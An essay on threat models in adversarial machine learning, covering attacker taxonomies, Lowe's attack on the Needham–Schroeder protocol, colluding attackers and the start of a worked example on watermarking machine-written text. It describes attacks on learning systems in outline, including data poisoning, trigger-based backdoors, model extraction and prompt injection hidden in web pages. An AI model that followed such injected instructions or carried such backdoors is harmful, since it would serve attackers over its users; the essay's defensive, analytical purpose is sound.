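# Threat models in adversarial machine learning and the attackers they leave out

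## Threat models and where the practice comes from

In computer security, a threat model is a description of the attackers a defence should withstand and the assumptions under which it should do so. A defence is any measure meant to keep an attacker from reaching a goal, such as a cipher, a spam filter, or a way of training an image classifier so that doctored pictures do not fool it. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Its researchers inherited the threat model from cryptography and software engineering, and the underlying idea goes back at least to the 1880s.

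An attacker, or adversary, is a party whose goal conflicts with the defender's. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, describes attackers by their goals, knowledge and capabilities, as does *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020). The "capabilities" heading covers a lot, so it is useful to treat three parts of it separately: position, timing and budget. Position is the role from which the attacker acts (user, data contributor, model supplier, server operator or insider). Timing covers when they can act and how long they can wait. Budget is the money, computing power or number of queries to the system available to them. Two attackers with the same goal and technical skill can differ in position, and that difference alone can decide whether an attack works.

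A trust boundary is a place in a system where data or control passes between parties who trust each other differently. When a visitor submits a web form, the text crosses a trust boundary between the visitor's browser and the company's server. A designer who leaves this boundary off a diagram of the system tends not to ask who else could send something across it.

### Why a security claim needs a threat model

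Carlini and colleagues warn that, without a threat model, claims about defences are often either impossible to falsify or trivially easy to falsify. Suppose a company says its image classifier is robust but doesn't specify which attacks count. A critic can change the classifier's answer by swapping the whole photograph for another one, or by breaking into the data centre and rewriting the model. The claim is easy to refute if those attacks count, but if the company can say they don't, it can dismiss any later attack on the same ground.

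Stating what the attacker may do removes the difficulty. In work on images, the usual rule is that the attacker may turn a picture $x$ into another picture $x'$ as long as the distance between them, $\mathcal{D}(x,x')$, stays within a limit $\epsilon$. With one common choice of distance, $\epsilon$ is simply the most by which the attacker may change any single pixel. "Robust" then becomes a quantity that one could in principle calculate:

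$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' : \mathcal{D}(x,x') \le \epsilon} L(f(x'), y)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $y$ is the correct label, and the loss $L$ measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. The formula takes the largest loss that any permitted alteration of each picture can cause, then averages over pictures. In practice nobody can search through all the permitted alterations, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and report the damage, which may be less than the worst case.

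The threat model also applies to people who attack a defence. If its designers claim robustness to alterations of up to 1.5 in straight-line distance, Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack paper must stay within that limit. Someone who fools the system using a different measure of distance has learned something useful about it but has not broken the defence, because its designers made no claim about such attacks.

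A precise threat model can still be a poor one. Serban and colleagues point out that a threat model describes a hypothetical attacker, who may have no real counterpart. Judging whether the description is realistic and complete for a given system requires knowledge of where people will use that system.

### Attacks on machine-learning systems

Developers build and deploy a machine-learning system in stages. They first collect data, such as labelled photographs or text from the web. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model does well on those data. In deployment, the finished model receives new inputs from users and other software.

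In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a deployed model so that the model gets it wrong. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Serban and colleagues date the first publication in the field to 2004, when researchers got spam past simple classifiers by changing the e-mails. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the data before training. A backdoor is a hidden rule inside a model. The model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the data or by supplying a doctored model to someone who builds on it.

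In model extraction, the attacker queries a model until they can reconstruct its parameters or build a working copy. In membership inference, an attack on privacy, the attacker works out whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in the training data. Prompt injection targets language models, which receive their instructions and the material they work on in the same stream of text. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or e-mail, and the model follows them when a user asks it to read the page or e-mail.

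These attackers have different kinds of access to the system. The evader is usually a user, the poisoner contributes data, and someone who writes a prompt injection may never interact with the system directly.

### Kerckhoffs and the captured code book

The oldest part of the practice concerns what the attacker knows. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. By "system" he meant the tables, code books and devices. The key stayed secret, and the correspondents could change it at will.

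Kerckhoffs based his argument on the number of people who hold the equipment. An army cannot change its cipher whenever it likes, as a few friends can, and once many officers carry the same code book, the enemy may capture a copy in any engagement. He added that one could see this risk without suspecting the clerks of corruption. Ciphers were also stolen, as when a Spaniard took the French commander Suchet's during Napoleon's war in Spain and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lérida.

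Kerckhoffs also disagreed with some authorities who thought a cipher was good enough if it held out for three or four hours, since battlefield orders soon go stale. He replied that a report from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it stays valuable for much longer, and that an enemy who has deciphered one message can immediately read every later message under the same key. In modern terms, they disagreed about the attacker's timing and budget.

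*Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form of the second requirement, which is that a system's security must lie only in the choice of its keys. The mathematician Claude Shannon put it more bluntly as "the enemy knows the system". Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. A defender should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and may keep a small secret only if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Their example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector that the defender adds to every model output. An attacker who knows roughly what an output should have been can subtract that from the output they see to recover the vector.

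### The attacker on the network

Kerckhoffs's enemy intercepts and reads messages. An attacker on a computer network can also change them. *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers* (Needham and Schroeder, 1978) presents protocols meant to let two parties verify each other's identities despite such an attacker. Needham and Schroeder assumed an intruder with a computer on every communication path, who can copy or alter parts of messages, replay old ones and send false ones. They admitted that this assumption might look extreme but called it "the only safe one" when designing such protocols.

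Dolev and Yao (1983), in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, defined this intruder mathematically. They treated encryption as unbreakable, so any successful attack had to exploit how a protocol used it. Their attacker can obtain every message on the network and is also "a legitimate user of the network", who can start a conversation with anyone and whom anyone can contact. Dolev, Even and Karp (1982) had already made a similar allowance.

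An example from Dolev and Yao shows why it matters that the attacker has a user account. In a public-key system, each user has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a secret key that only they can use to decrypt it. In the example protocol, A encrypts a secret text with B's public key and sends it to B with A's name attached, unencrypted, as the sender. B confirms receipt by encrypting the text with the sender's public key and sending it back. An attacker Z intercepts A's message, replaces A's name with Z's own and passes it on. B follows the protocol, encrypts the secret with Z's public key and sends it to Z, who reads it. A wiretapper without an account could not do this, because they would have no public key for B to use.

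### Lowe's attack on the Needham–Schroeder protocol

One of the protocols in the 1978 paper uses public keys and has seven messages. Four of them fetch the two parties' keys from a server. The other three do the real work, with the help of nonces, which are random numbers that a party generates for a single run of the protocol. Writing $\{\ldots\}_{K_B}$ for a message encrypted under B's public key, they go as follows:

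1. A sends B a new nonce and A's own name: $\{N_A, A\}_{K_B}$.
2. B returns that nonce along with a new one: $\{N_A, N_B\}_{K_A}$.
3. A returns B's nonce: $\{N_B\}_{K_B}$.

Only B could have read $N_A$ in the opening message, so A concludes that the reply came from B. Only A could have read $N_B$ in the reply, so B concludes that A is at the other end. B's conclusion is the weak one, because A can read $N_B$ and then unknowingly pass it to somebody else.

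Seventeen years later, *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) showed how to make A do that. The intruder I is an ordinary user of the network, and the attack begins when A chooses to open a session with I.

1. A sends I the usual opening, $\{N_A, A\}_{K_I}$. The intruder decrypts it and now knows $N_A$.
2. The intruder opens a second session, with B, while posing as A: $\{N_A, A\}_{K_B}$.
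3. B answers A with $\{N_A, N_B\}_{K_A}$. The intruder intercepts the message but cannot read it.
4. The intruder forwards it, unread, to A.
5. A was expecting just such a reply from I. A decrypts it, takes $N_B$ to be the intruder's nonce, and returns it as $\{N_B\}_{K_I}$.
6. The intruder decrypts that, learns $N_B$, and sends B the last message, $\{N_B\}_{K_B}$.

B now believes that A has opened a session with it. A has followed every rule and doesn't know that B is involved. The intruder can do further damage if the two nonces serve as shared secrets to authenticate later messages, as Needham and Schroeder, and others after them, had suggested. Lowe observed that if B is a bank, the intruder can include both nonces in an order to transfer £1000 from A's account to the intruder's.

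The repair adds B's name to B's reply, making it $\{B, N_A, N_B\}_{K_A}$. A, who is expecting a reply from I, then finds B's name in it and stops. Lowe at first only conjectured that the repaired protocol was safe. In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe (1996) used an automated checker to find the attack, ran the same checker on a small system using the repaired protocol, and proved that if the small system was secure, a system of any size was too.

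The 1978 assumptions already allowed an intruder to intercept and forward messages and to send false ones. Lowe's intruder is also a legitimate user of the network. An outsider with the same control over messages would fail because it lacks the key to decrypt A's nonce. In 1983, Dolev and Yao had described an attacker who was also a user, but their proofs covered protocols in which two users encrypt, decrypt and attach names while passing one secret text. An exchange of new nonces falls outside that class. No one published what such an attacker could do to this protocol until 1995.

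People who know the protocol well disagree about what Lowe had found. Needham (2000), in *Keynote Address*, recalled that the 1978 paper had been "quite explicit" that the people were honest, the programs were correct, and the environment around them was "thoroughly wicked". Anderson and Bond, in *Protocol Analysis, Composability and Computation*, write that the protocol's inventors claimed only to protect honest insiders from dishonest outsiders. Paulson, in *The Descent of BAN*, considers the attack a classic case of a disagreement about working assumptions. On this view, the protocol had been sound under its original assumptions, and Lowe changed them.

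The 1978 paper does not fully support the recollection. Needham and Schroeder wrote that each party has a secure environment in which to compute, and that they were offering a service to parties who choose to communicate securely, but they did not write that the parties are honest. They even mentioned a "miscreant" with a public key and a "shoddy" authentication server whose damage they wanted to contain. When they explained their other main protocol, which uses shared keys, they warned that if one message left out the intended recipient's name, an intruder could cause A to talk unknowingly to some X instead of B. X would need a key on file with the server, so they seem to have considered both the risk that a registered party could be the wrong recipient and the remedy, which was to include the name in the message. They did not apply this reasoning to the reply in the public-key protocol,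 but they closed by warning that protocols like theirs are prone to "extremely subtle errors".

Eleven years later, Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989) put the assumption in print in *A Logic of Authentication*, which presented a method of reasoning about such protocols. They stated that they allowed for hostile intruders but did not attempt to deal with "the authentication of an untrustworthy principal", where a principal is any party to the protocol.

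In *Environmental Requirements for Authentication Protocols*, Canetti, Meadows and Syverson trace a second attack to the same source. Needham and Schroeder took for granted that old session keys, the temporary keys for single conversations, would stay secret. Denning and Sacco dropped that assumption in 1981. Their intruder has recorded the message that delivered a session key to B and has later obtained the key. When the intruder resends the message, B accepts the old key as new, and the intruder can answer B's challenge. Denning and Sacco changed what the attacker knows, whereas Lowe changed the attacker's position. The model that Canetti and colleagues describe as standard includes both changes. A hostile party controls the network and may work with corrupt participants, whom honest ones cannot recognise, and old session keys may leak. They doubt that this model is final, because it leaves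 out attackers who break a session key while the session is still running.

### Threat modelling as a design step at Microsoft

Cryptographers could define an attacker in a few lines of a paper, but a software company needed a procedure that engineers could repeat for every product. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) asked all Microsoft product teams to identify threats during the design phase, before anyone looked for flaws in the code, and gave them a checklist of six threat types, abbreviated STRIDE. The paper appeared in an internal journal, and Shostack writes in *20 Years of STRIDE* that the public could not read it for over a decade.

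Towards the end, Kohnfelder and Garg listed dangers that software cannot fully deal with. One was a rogue administrator, whom they thought the company could do very little about. Another was a trusted supplier, Microsoft included, whose product sends users' data back to the supplier without their permission. They asked teams to identify which of these problems they were leaving unaddressed and to explain clearly why, but did not expect teams to solve them.

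People have used the term "threat model" loosely ever since. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, Shostack (2008) distinguishes "what's your threat model?", which is a question about requirements, from "can I see your threat model analysis?", which asks to see a study of a design. The easiest way to keep the two apart is to reserve "threat model" for the statement and "threat modelling" for the work that leads to it.

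By the mid-2000s, threat modeling began with a data-flow diagram, which shows a system's users, processes and data stores and the data flowing between them. Dotted lines mark the trust boundaries. Shostack places a boundary wherever the two sides operate at different levels of privilege. In *Threat Modeling*, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues admit that boundaries are the most subjective part of the diagram. Their example is an imaginary company whose sales staff send accounting files from their laptops to a central server. In the first version of the diagram, data flow into an analysis database and nobody reads them. They argue that whoever reads the database belongs in the diagram for security reasons, even though the customer had not mentioned a reader and a designer might call the matter out of scope. They also redraw the laptops as outside parties, because an attacker can communicate with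 the server without using the company's software. Some of the attackers they consider are employees authorized to open the database. They warn that without a systematic method, a threat model will contain only what its writers know and happen to remember at the time.

### Omitted, excluded and untested attackers

An attacker can be missing from a security paper in three ways, each of which calls for a different response. An omitted attacker is relevant to the paper's claim, but the authors neither consider that attacker nor rule them out. An excluded attacker is one the authors name and rule out by an assumption. An untested attacker falls within the threat model, but the experiments do not represent them.

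Suppose a paper claims that sellers on an online marketplace cannot get pictures of banned goods past a filter that screens photographs. The paper's threat model describes a seller who knows how the filter works and retouches pictures before uploading them.

- Omitted: the marketplace retrains the filter every month on photographs that sellers themselves have labelled. A seller could mislabel a few hundred pictures and wait. The authors never mention this.
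- Excluded: the authors write that they assume the marketplace's own moderators are honest. A moderator who takes bribes could defeat the filter, and they have said that they do not address that case.
- Untested: in the experiments, all the retouched pictures come from attacks that other researchers designed against an older filter. Nobody in the experiments used any knowledge of the new one, although the threat model grants it to the seller.

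If a seller who has studied the new filter gets past it, the claim is false, because the threat model covers that seller. A bribed moderator's success would not refute the claim, since the threat model excludes bribery, but people could still dispute whether a marketplace can rely on honest moderators. Carlini and colleagues make a similar exclusion when they set aside attackers who flip bits in a model's memory or plant backdoors, on the ground that defences against adversarial examples address a different problem. The threat model neither includes nor excludes the patient seller who mislabels pictures, so the two sides can argue indefinitely about whether that seller's success refutes the claim. An attacker counts as omitted only if the attack is relevant to the claim. A paper about the filter need not mention a burglar who steals the server, because the theft does not put banned goods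 on sale.

By these definitions, Needham and Schroeder omitted the dishonest participant in 1978, and Burrows, Abadi and Needham excluded the same attacker in 1989. Needham's later account would make the 1978 case an exclusion as well. The printed text is the better guide, because an engineer choosing a protocol for a bank in 1985 could read the paper but could not have known its unstated assumptions.

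## What can be reasoned out about which attackers matter

An engineer can answer some questions about attackers before running experiments. Suppose two attackers want the same thing, and one can do everything the other can. A defence that stops the more capable attacker will stop both, so testing against the weaker one adds nothing. How much testing this saves depends on how finely one describes an attacker, and the descriptions have grown more detailed over the past twenty years.

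### The parts of an attacker

The six parts of an attacker are goal, knowledge, position, timing, budget and capability. Capability here means only the actions the attacker can take, such as changing pixels or adding training examples.

The early accounts had fewer parts. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, published by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues in 2006, set out a taxonomy of attacks on learning systems. Its later version, summarised in eCampusOntario's *Categories of Attacks*, has three headings: influence, specificity and security violation. Influence separates attackers who can change the training data from those who can only work on the finished model. Specificity is whether the attacker cares about one particular input or many. The violation is the harm, such as letting spam through or blocking so much legitimate mail that people switch the filter off. Specificity and violation describe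 the attacker's goal, while influence mixes capability with timing. The taxonomy has no separate heading for what the attacker knows. In 2011, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Huang, Joseph and colleagues, added a discussion of how a particular application limits what an attacker can do.

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, divided knowledge into three and put control beside it. A feature, in their account, is any property of an input that the model uses, such as a pixel or a permission that an Android app requests. The letters of FAIL stand for:

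- Features: which features the attacker knows about.
- Algorithm: how much the attacker knows about the learning algorithm and the model it produced.
- Instances: which training examples the attacker has.
- Leverage: which features the attacker can change.

Budget is a separate limit on the number of queries or poisoned examples. Suciu and colleagues wanted the finer division because commercial systems don't fit the usual labels. A malware detector may have a publicly known design, private training data, and a mixture of known features (the system calls a program makes) and undisclosed ones (the program's reputation score). "Black-box" doesn't describe an attacker with this partial knowledge, and researchers had already used the term for attackers with different knowledge of the features.

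They then checked whether the papers on nine published attacks stated the attacker's limits on each dimension and varied them in experiments. Five of the papers did not specify which features the attacker could change, although the attacks assumed control over all of them, or, in four cases, which features the attacker knew. The other four papers stated everything relevant, but each left at least one dimension out of its experiments.

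Suciu and colleagues also examined whether each of four defences hides something from the attacker or makes the attack harder. None of the four acts on more than two of the dimensions, and only one, which simplifies inputs before they reach the model, restricts leverage. Another, RONI ("reject on negative impact"), discards training examples that noticeably worsen the model. They interpret RONI as relying on a secret training set and not accounting for attackers who are well informed in other respects. Their own attack, StingRay, adds a batch of training examples that each do little harm but together change the model's output for one chosen item. RONI reversed none of the successful attacks in the two applications where it could run. The attacker in that test knew everything, including the training set, so the result shows that RONI fails when the training set isn't secret. The test doesn't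 show whether RONI would stop an attacker who doesn't know the training set.

The longest description so far comes from Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge". They write a threat model as a list of seven items:

$$\mathrm{TM} = (\mathrm{Obj},\ \mathrm{Role},\ \mathrm{Cap},\ \mathrm{Opt},\ K_M,\ I,\ K_D)$$

Obj is the attacker's goal. Role is the attacker's position, which has eight possible values, from the owner of the raw data, through the suppliers of code and models, to the client who queries the finished system. Cap records whether the attacker breaks the rules of that role or follows them while using whatever they see. Opt records whether they adjust each query based on earlier answers. Duddu and colleagues call an attacker who does this adaptive, a word that most machine-learning papers reserve for an attacker who knows how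 the defence works and designs the attack against it. $K_M$ and $K_D$ are the attacker's knowledge of the model and of the data, and $I$ is the number of queries they can make, which can be none, one, a fixed number, or unlimited.

The list covers timing only indirectly, in that a role implies a stage at which its holder can act. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) includes timing for AI agents, which are language models that use tools and keep a memory. It describes attackers by their position, knowledge, goal and persistence, where persistence is either a single interaction or a campaign over many sessions. It also sorts attacks by the time between planting the harmful content and the harm. That delay may fall within one call to the model, within one session or across sessions, or it may be unbounded, as when someone hides a trigger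 in the model's parameters.

### When one attacker covers another

$S(A)$ is the set of all plans that attacker A can carry out, where each plan includes every step of an attack from first to last. A covers B if they have the same goal and $S(B) \subseteq S(A)$, meaning that A can carry out every plan B can. A defence stops an attacker if none of the attacker's plans reaches the goal.

It follows that a defence that stops A also stops B. Every plan in $S(B)$ is also in $S(A)$, so A could carry it out too. Because the defence stops A, none of these plans reaches A's goal, which is also B's goal.

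Few real defences stop everything, so a version with probabilities is more useful. If $p(s)$ is the chance that plan $s$ succeeds against the defence, then

$$\max_{s \in S(B)} p(s) \;\le\; \max_{s \in S(A)} p(s)$$

The right-hand side takes the maximum over a set that includes everything on the left, so A's best chance is at least as good as B's.

Both versions assume that a plan's success depends on the plan, not on who carries it out. Suppose a company logs everything its employees do but lets visitors browse anonymously. An employee has more access than a visitor but may be unable to act anonymously, as a visitor can. The employee therefore covers the visitor as an attacker only if the employee can also visit anonymously outside work.

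*Systematic Classification of Attackers via Bounded Model Checking* (2019) defines two ways in which one attacker can be stronger than another. It treats an attacker as a set of capabilities. One attacker is less capable than another if their capabilities are a proper subset of the other's, and less powerful if the security requirements they can break are a proper subset of those the other can break. Anyone can compare capabilities by reading the two descriptions, but comparing power takes a model checker, a program that searches through the possible behaviours of the system with the attacker in it. If a full search would take too long, the program looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. By the proof above, a more capable attacker is at least as powerful, as long as nothing forces them to use the extra capabilities. The reverse doesn't hold, since two attackers with no capability in common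 may be able to break exactly the same requirements.

Knowledge is the easiest part of an attacker to put in order. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, order it for attacks on image classifiers by treating each item of knowledge as an oracle, which answers the attacker's queries. Roughly, one oracle dominates another if an attacker could quickly work out the second one's answers from the first one's. An attacker who has the model can compute its score for every label, and one who sees the scores can pick the highest. Full knowledge of the model therefore dominates seeing the scores, which dominates seeing only the final label.

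Some kinds of attacker knowledge can't be ranked against each other. Take a copy of the training pictures and a supply of new pictures from the same source: neither gives the attacker the other. Fenaux and Kerschbaum handle such pairs by combining the two oracles into one that dominates both.

### From 48 attackers to eight

Take the marketplace filter again, the one that screens sellers' photographs for banned goods. To keep the example small, suppose that the company hires people to label its training pictures, and that each position comes with a fixed set of actions and a fixed budget. The other four parts can vary:

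| Part | Possible values | Ordered? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | get a picture of banned goods accepted; get a rival's permitted picture rejected | no |
| Knowledge | sees only "accepted" or "rejected"; also knows the filter's design; also knows its parameters | yes |
| Position | seller; labeller of training pictures; supplier of the base model; server operator | no |
| Timing | one attempt; repeated attempts over several months | yes |

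This gives $2 \times 3 \times 4 \times 2 = 48$ attackers. An attacker who knows the parameters can ignore them, and one who has several months can make a single attempt and stop. Keeping only the highest level of knowledge and the longer timing is therefore enough, which leaves $2 \times 1 \times 4 \times 1 = 8$. Each of the other 40 has the same goal and position as one of these eight, and no more knowledge or time.

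The list cannot be shortened further. By definition, an attacker cannot cover another who has a different goal. When two attackers share a goal but hold different positions, each has a plan that the other lacks. Of the seller and the labeller, only the seller can upload pictures and only the labeller can label training data. The supplier can doctor the base model before the marketplace receives it, and the operator can change the software while it runs.

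Chu similarly describes the actors who might attack an agent as "not totally ordered", because a malicious operator and a malicious supplier expose different parts of the system and call for different controls, although Chu's diagram does place position on a scale from weak to strong. Chu also gives a short proof that a defence which inspects only one part of an agent cannot detect an attack whose harmful content lies wholly in another part, since the defence receives the same input with or without the attack. This is close to true by definition, but it is a useful check on any plan to test a defence from only one position.

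The count of eight depends on how the table is set up. If the operator can also open a seller's account, the operator can do everything the seller can, and six attackers remain. If "timing" meant a choice between acting before training and acting after deployment, neither option would include the other, and 16 would remain.

### The argument for testing only the strongest attacker

Researchers who test a defence against a single very strong attacker rely, usually without spelling it out, on an argument like this:

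1. The list contains every attacker relevant to the claim.
2. One attacker on the list covers all the others.
3. Even that attacker's best plan fails against the defence.
4. So the defence stops every relevant attacker.

The conclusion does follow from the premises, and the trouble lies in establishing them.

Covering cannot show that the list of attackers is complete, because it only removes attackers from the list. If the marketplace's engineers had not thought of the labellers, they would have started with 36 attackers and ended with six, and the arithmetic would not have shown that any were missing.

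No attacker in the marketplace example covers all the others either. Researchers could invent one for each goal by merging the positions, as Fenaux and Kerschbaum merge oracles. This attacker would sell goods, label pictures, supply the base model and run the server, but whoever runs the server can switch the filter off. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real–Ideal Paradigm* (2026) observes that any system withstands an adversary who sees and corrupts nothing, and that none withstands an omnipotent one. If researchers keep adding powers to the attacker, the defence will eventually fail, and they will learn nothing from the failure about the attackers they started with.

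When attacker A covers attacker B, a defence that stops A also stops B, but one that fails against A may or may not stop B. Suciu and colleagues ran a known evasion attack against a classifier of handwritten digits. An attacker with full knowledge succeeded 80% of the time, but the success rate fell to 3% when the researchers hid a three-pixel border, about a third of each picture, from the attacker. Someone who had tested only the fully informed attacker would have rejected this classifier, although it might have worked well against attackers who cannot see everything.

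It is more informative to look for the strongest attackers that the defence withstands. Protocol analysts do this with software. *Trust a Few* (2026) describes how Jacomme and Kremer studied logins that need more than one proof of identity. They built threat models from single capabilities, such as malware on a device, phishing, and users who skip a step, and compared protocols by the threat models under which each security property held. Once a property fails under one combination of capabilities, it also fails under every larger combination, so the program can skip those. The search may end with several maximal attackers, none of whom covers another.

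The third premise, that the attacker's best plan fails, is the hardest to check, because researchers can only observe particular attack algorithms, and even a strong attacker may use a weak algorithm. Fenaux and Kerschbaum compared two published attacks on what appears to be the same defended classifier, which mislabels 15.1% of unaltered pictures. Both attackers knew the model's parameters. One attack raised the error rate to 21.3% and the other to 47.0%. The more successful attacker also knew the loss function used in training, but Fenaux and Kerschbaum doubt that this explains the gap. They think it more likely that the weaker attack uses the available information poorly. A team that ran only the weaker attack would have concluded that full knowledge of the model barely helps.

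The same caution applies to the weaker attackers in the experiments by Suciu and colleagues. One attacker, who had 80% of the victim's training set plus some other pictures from the same source, succeeded 19% of the time. In earlier work by Papernot and colleagues, an attacker with limited knowledge of the training data succeeded more than 80% of the time. Suciu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the earlier team generated extra data to train its practice model. So the 3% above is a figure for one algorithm used by a poorly informed attacker, and a better algorithm might do more with the same information.

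The inequality between A and B holds despite some results that seem to contradict it. When Suciu and colleagues used StingRay to poison an image classifier, an attacker who could alter only three-quarters of each picture succeeded 78% of the time, while one who could alter all of it succeeded 70% of the time. They conclude that success "may not be monotonic in terms of knowledge levels", and suggest that the limited attacker's smaller changes make the poisoned pictures less conspicuous as a group. With 100 targets and some randomness in the training software, chance could explain the eight-point gap. Even if the gap is real, the unrestricted attacker could have left a quarter of each picture alone, but the algorithm didn't try that. Some defences cause a similar failure by hiding the gradients, the slopes that many attack algorithms follow, from an attacker who could have succeeded another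 way.

### Attackers who work together

The covering argument compares attackers one at a time, so it leaves out attackers who cooperate. Two attackers can divide the steps of a plan that may belong to neither $S(A)$ nor $S(B)$, so a defence can stop each of them separately and still fail against the pair. At the marketplace, a labeller could mark every training picture that shows a small blue sticker as permitted, and a seller could then put blue stickers on banned goods. Neither could do this alone, because the labeller cannot upload the goods and the seller cannot plant the sticker rule in the model.

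Duddu and colleagues studied this kind of collusion in machine learning, where one party carries out an attack and uses the result to improve another party's attack. In their example, one attacker sends a model thousands of queries to find a single adversarial example and discards the other answers. A second attacker who wants to copy the model could buy those answers or share the cost of the queries.

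Attackers can collude in two ways. In train-test collusion, one attacker poisons the training data so that the model memorises more or treats groups of people more unequally, and a second attacker exploits this once the model is running. In test-time collusion, both attack the finished model, and the first gives the second what it needs, such as likely training records or a working copy of the model.

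Duddu and colleagues predict which pairs of attacks will help each other by looking for a factor that links them. One table records what each attack changes, and another records what makes each attack more effective. If the first attack increases a factor and the second works better when that factor is high, they predict that collusion will help. Poisoning, for instance, adds rare cases to the training data, and models tend to memorise rare cases, which makes it easier to infer whether a given record was in the training set. If the second attack works worse when the factor is high, they predict that collusion won't help. If the attacks share no factor, the method yields no prediction.

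They applied the method to 40 earlier papers on attacks that strengthen other attacks, and it accounted for the collusion in them. This is weak support, because the factors came from the existing literature in the first place. The five predictions that nobody had tested before are better evidence:

| First attacker | Second attacker's aim | Measure | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
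| poisons the training data | copy the model | accuracy of the copy (object pictures) | 85.9% | 75.7–78.9% |
| copies the model | tell whether 45% or 55% of the training faces were male | correct answers | 70% | 98–99% |
| reconstructs training pictures | tell whether a picture was in the training data | members found, at a false-alarm rate of 0.01 | 1.5% | 2.1–3.5% |
| reconstructs training pictures | infer a person's sex | score on which 50 is chance and 100 is perfect | 69.3 | 71.5–74.0 |
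| reconstructs training pictures | tell whether the share of one sex was 50% or 90% | correct answers | 63.4% | 80.8–87.7% |

The ranges cover different amounts or kinds of help. In three cases, pictures reconstructed by the first attacker replaced a quarter, a half or three-quarters of the second attacker's own data.

All five results were in the direction Duddu and colleagues had predicted, but they differ in strength. The clearest gain comes from copying the model. When the two possible shares were closer together, at 47.5% and 52.5%, the second attacker's success rose from 55%, little better than chance, to more than 96%. The gain in detecting members of the training data is small, and was even smaller on a second set of pictures, from 2.5% to at most 2.8%. It also shrank when reconstructions made up three-quarters of the data, perhaps because errors in the reconstructed pictures add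 up.

Poisoning is the one case in which the paper predicted no gain, and the result is hard to interpret. The copy of the model got worse, as predicted, but so did the model itself, whose accuracy fell from 87.4% to between 74.7% and 78.2%. On a harder set of pictures, the model's accuracy fell from 62.2% to about half that. A copy of a damaged model will be less accurate for that reason alone. The copy also agreed with the original less often in most of the runs, which fits the prediction better. The paper's text gives the amount of poison as 0.05% to 0.2% of the training data, but its results table gives 5% to 20%.

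The four successful cases of collusion are also less of a problem for the covering argument than they seem, because one attacker could fill both roles. In the copied-model case, both attackers are outsiders who can query the model, and one patient outsider could copy it and then run the second attack alone. In the other three, the first attacker has full access to the model, as a participant in shared training might, and could also pursue the second attacker's aim if given the same additional data. A list that combines every goal with every position already includes both of these attackers. Duddu and colleagues make a related adjustment to their method, because a second attacker who already has full access to the model has no use for a stolen copy and so no reason to collude with whoever stole it.

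More knowledge doesn't replace a partner in the same way when the partner holds a different position. A seller who knows every parameter of the filter still cannot label its training pictures. Duddu and colleagues' experiments include no successful case of this kind, because the only experiment that combined poisoning with a later attack was one where they predicted no gain. The evidence that such pairs succeed comes from the earlier papers they collected, including work by Tramèr and colleagues in which poisoned data made it easier to infer who was in the training set.

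For the marketplace, this means adding attackers who hold two positions at once. The four positions make six pairs, and each pair can have either of two goals, which gives 12 joint attackers. Together, these cover the original eight. Half of the 12 include the server operator, who can defeat the filter alone. If the designers explicitly assume that the operator is not an attacker, six joint attackers remain: the seller with the labeller, the seller with the supplier, and the labeller with the supplier, each with either goal.

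## How to list the attackers for one defence, with a worked example

The procedure below produces a list of attackers for a single defence, which the covering argument can then shorten. The procedure combines software engineers' diagrams and checklists with the distinction between omitted, excluded and untested attackers.

1. State the claim precisely enough that an attacker could prove it false.
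2. Draw a data-flow diagram of the system in which the defence will run, including the people who act on its output.
3. Mark the trust boundaries.
4. At each element of the diagram, ask who could act there and what they would gain.
5. Apply STRIDE to each element, to find harms that the previous step missed.
6. Remove any attacker whom another attacker on the list covers.
7. Record each excluded attacker with the reason for the exclusion.
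8. Decide which of the remaining attackers to test, and what would count as success for each.

A watermark for machine-written text is a good defence to practise on because several kinds of people have reasons to attack one, and researchers have already carried out many of the attacks.

### The watermark and its two claims

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each new token, it calculates a score for every entry in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one entry. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to bias that draw. Before each token, the generator uses the preceding token or tokens to split the vocabulary pseudo-randomly into a "green" list and a "red" list, and adds a constant $\delta$ to the score of every green token. The model then tends to choose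 green tokens when many tokens would do, but the bias changes almost nothing when only one fits. In the public version anyone may know the rule for the split, and in the private version the rule also depends on a secret key.

The detector doesn't need the model. It rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens, $|s|_G$, in a passage of $T$ tokens. If a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is green at each step, it calculates

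$$z = \frac{|s|_G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

If a writer doesn't know the lists, $z$ is usually near 0 and exceeds 4 about three times in 100,000. In one example from the paper, a passage of 36 tokens contained 28 green ones, where chance would give 9, so $z$ was above 7.

Anyone who relies on this watermark accepts two claims. The removal claim is that text from the model still triggers the detector after editing, unless the editing ruins it. The origin claim is that text which triggers the detector came from the model. Kirchenbauer and colleagues make both claims, writing that nobody can remove the mark without changing a significant fraction of the tokens, and that a high score leaves them "extremely certain that this text is machine generated".

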